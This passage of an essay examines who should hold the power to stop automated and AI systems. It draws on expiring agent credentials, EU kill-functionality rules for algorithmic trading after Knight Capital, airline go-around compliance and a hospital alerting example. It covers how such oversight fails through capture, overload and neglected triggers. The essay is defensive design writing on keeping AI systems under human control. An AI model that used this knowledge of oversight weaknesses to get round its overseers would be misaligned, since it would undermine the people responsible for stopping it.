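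Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, a security executive quoted by IT Brew, recommends giving agents credentials that expire, so that an agent stops unless somebody renews its access. This works as long as the person renewing the credentials checks what the agent has been doing. Someone who has to renew 50 credentials every morning will probably stop checking by the second week.

### What the EU requires of trading firms

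The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers algorithmic trading, in which software decides what to trade or how to carry out an order. It requires an investment firm to have a "kill functionality", meaning it can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. Cancelling orders would not have undone Knight's 4 million completed trades, and it doesn't stop a faulty program from sending new orders. The firm must therefore also be able to shut down the program without disrupting the market.

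Several of the other requirements correspond closely to what went wrong at Knight.

| Knight in 2012 | EU rule |
|---|---|
| Nobody checked the installation on the eighth server | A person chosen by senior management reviews every material change beforehand |
| The monitoring screen ran late and gave no warnings | Warnings must appear within five seconds |
| The router repeated orders without limit | After a set number of repetitions, the system shuts off until a designated member of staff turns it back on |
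| Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect | The firm has a policy on using the kill functionality and tests its emergency arrangements every year |

Under the rule on repeated orders, the machine triggers the stop and a designated person decides when to restart. This suits a fast system because a person who had to order the stop would act after most of the damage was done, while a needless automatic stop lasts only until the designated person has checked it.

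The regulation also tries to give some power to people who don't profit from the trading. Compliance staff, who check that a firm obeys the law, must at all times have either direct access to the kill functionality or contact with someone who has it. Direct access makes them more independent, because an officer who can only telephone needs a trader to pick up and agree. But an officer who rarely uses the control may cancel the wrong orders, so the firm has to train her. The regulation requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of the software and enough authority to challenge the people running it.

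The trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk controller must both watch the algorithm while it trades. The controller must not be the trader's subordinate. The firm must also test its contact procedures for evenings and weekends, so that people with enough authority can reach one another in an emergency.

These rules don't make one person the holder. They refer to the "person or persons" with access to the kill functionality, and one of their stated aims is to reduce firms' dependence on any one person. A role with deputies would meet that aim, but a firm could also give six traders access and leave it unclear which of them must use it. The monitoring staff do have a duty to take remedial action where necessary, which is more than the hospital's original policy required of anyone.

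It is hard to know how well the rules work in practice. In February 2026, the EU's financial markets regulator issued guidance because national supervisors had diverged in how they checked firms' governance, testing and controls on orders (ESMA, 2026). Firms in different countries may therefore have faced quite different demands under the same rules.

### Pilots who land anyway

An airliner's crew has most of what the appointment gives the site manager. An approach is unstable if, at a set height above the ground, the aircraft is, for example, too fast, sinking too quickly or off its path. Airline policy then requires a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. The pilots have the authority, the skill, the duty and a trigger fixed in advance. Yet they rarely go around when policy requires it. About 4% of approaches are unstable, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's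 *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study for the foundation, reports that only about 3% of those unstable approaches end in a go-around. At these rates, crews make the required go-around in about 12 of the 400 or so unstable approaches in every 10,000.

This is the most serious evidence against relying on a named holder, but the 3% figure comes from sources dating from about 2011, supported by airlines that spoke off the record. It also doesn't mean that the other 97% of crews were wrong to land. Most policies require a go-around when a single limit is exceeded, while a definition used by the US aviation regulator counts an approach as unstable only when more than two limits are exceeded. Crews also reported a potentially hazardous outcome in about one go-around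 in ten. Blajev and Curtis thought the Foundation's guidelines might be encouraging go-arounds from approaches with very little risk, and proposed new guidelines. Still, according to an earlier Foundation study, a go-around could have prevented 83% of the accidents over 16 years in which an aircraft ran off the runway.

To find out why crews land, the project surveyed 2,340 pilots. Those who had recently experienced both a go-around and a landing from an unstable approach recalled one or the other, assigned at random. On a six-point scale, pilots recalling a go-around rated the risk from the instability at 4.2, and those recalling a landing rated it at 2.4. Some of this gap probably reflects a real difference in risk, because the approaches that ended in go-arounds more often involved wind shear or a contaminated runway. Hindsight may also account for some of it, since the pilots knew how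 the flight had ended.

Fear of punishment explains little of why pilots continue unstable approaches. No more than 7% of pilots in any group thought their company reprimanded crews for going around, while more than 40% in every group thought it reprimanded them for landing from an unstable approach. The pilots mostly distrusted the criteria for going around, which they considered unrealistic, and most of those who landed recalled a fairly normal landing. Each uneventful landing gives a crew more reason to disregard the rule.

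The site manager could easily learn the same lesson. If the hourly trigger fires twice a month and the alert always turns out to be sound, she will soon ignore the trigger. The hospital should set the triggers with the people who will use them, and revise any that rarely find a fault.

Somebody also has to notice when the holder ignores a trigger. Blajev and Curtis found airline managers largely disengaged from the problem. Only 164 of the 880 visits to their survey for managers led to a completed answer. They recommend that airlines set targets for compliance, follow up every landing from an unstable approach without punishing the crew, and install automatic warnings where they can. A couple of airlines told the project that their compliance was close to 100%. These claims are unverified, but if they are right, pilots with the same authority behave very differently depending on how their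 company follows up. At the hospital, the medical director would ask about each time the alert stayed on after a trigger.

### How a single holder can fail

A holder can be captured, which means she comes to serve the people she is supposed to restrain. In most large companies, according to Wallace's article in MIT Sloan Management Review, the real power to stop a model belongs to someone whose main job is to ship products and meet revenue targets. An outsider could hold the power instead, but would know less about the product. The EU trading rules address this by having the trader and the independent controller monitor trading together. The hospital can do something similar by having an IT analyst explain the fault and the site manager decide.

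The holder may also have too much to do. Wallace writes that most large companies now run hundreds of AI systems. If one person held the authority over 300 of them and each produced one trigger a month, she would face about ten a day. At 20 minutes each, they would take more than three hours a day on top of her ordinary job. An organisation with many systems needs several holders, each with a clear list of systems, and it should count triggers before deciding how many holders to appoint.

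Knight's senior staff were watchful, but they could do little with a screen that did not show the limits, which they had to remember. The site manager's screen needs to show the number of pages in the past hour next to the number that obliges her to act, and how old the figures are. Otherwise she will have to remember the limits when she is busiest.

Finally, a named person is easy to blame. Duffus and May write that regulators want someone to be accountable by name when an AI system fails, and an organisation could meet that demand by naming a junior employee and giving her nothing else. The appointment can guard against this by also naming the people who must supply what she needs. If the head of IT is responsible for the login and the medical director for the rota of deputies, an expired password on Saturday night is the head of IT's failure. The holder's notes also protect her, because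 they show what she knew when she decided.

### Keeping everyone else watching

Naming a holder may make everybody else less watchful. Suppose 20 people at a hospital each have a 5% chance of noticing a faulty alert within an hour. If they notice independently, the chance that at least one of them does is about 64%. If the site manager is named holder and her chance rises to 50%, the combined chance rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 81%. But if her 19 colleagues now leave it to her and their chances drop to 1% each, the combined chance falls to about 59%. A holder everybody relies on could therefore leave the hospital slightly worse at spotting faults than before, although it would act faster on the ones it spotted.

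It is best to let all staff report a suspected fault and to make one person responsible for answering each report and deciding whether to suspend the system. A nurse who reports odd pages doesn't need to be sure there is a fault, know how the software works or defend a suspension to a consultant, so reporting is easy for her. The site manager should phone her back within 15 minutes, even if only to say that the pages were correct.

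The person who decides depends on hearing from people who may be afraid to speak up, and the pilots' survey gives this some support. Someone had prompted the crew to go around in 56% of the go-arounds that pilots recalled, compared with 13% of the landings. Part of the difference is to be expected, because somebody has to suggest a go-around before it can begin. But pilots who had landed were also more likely to say that the authority structure in the cockpit had inhibited them from calling for a go-around.

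The holder can hear the alarm and still make the wrong decision, so the hospital's appointment lets either deputy suspend the alert after she has refused. Only the medical director can turn it back on. A nurse who still thinks her patients look well after the site manager has said no can phone the senior doctor on call. This will cause a few more needless suspensions, but the printed checks make those easier to tolerate.
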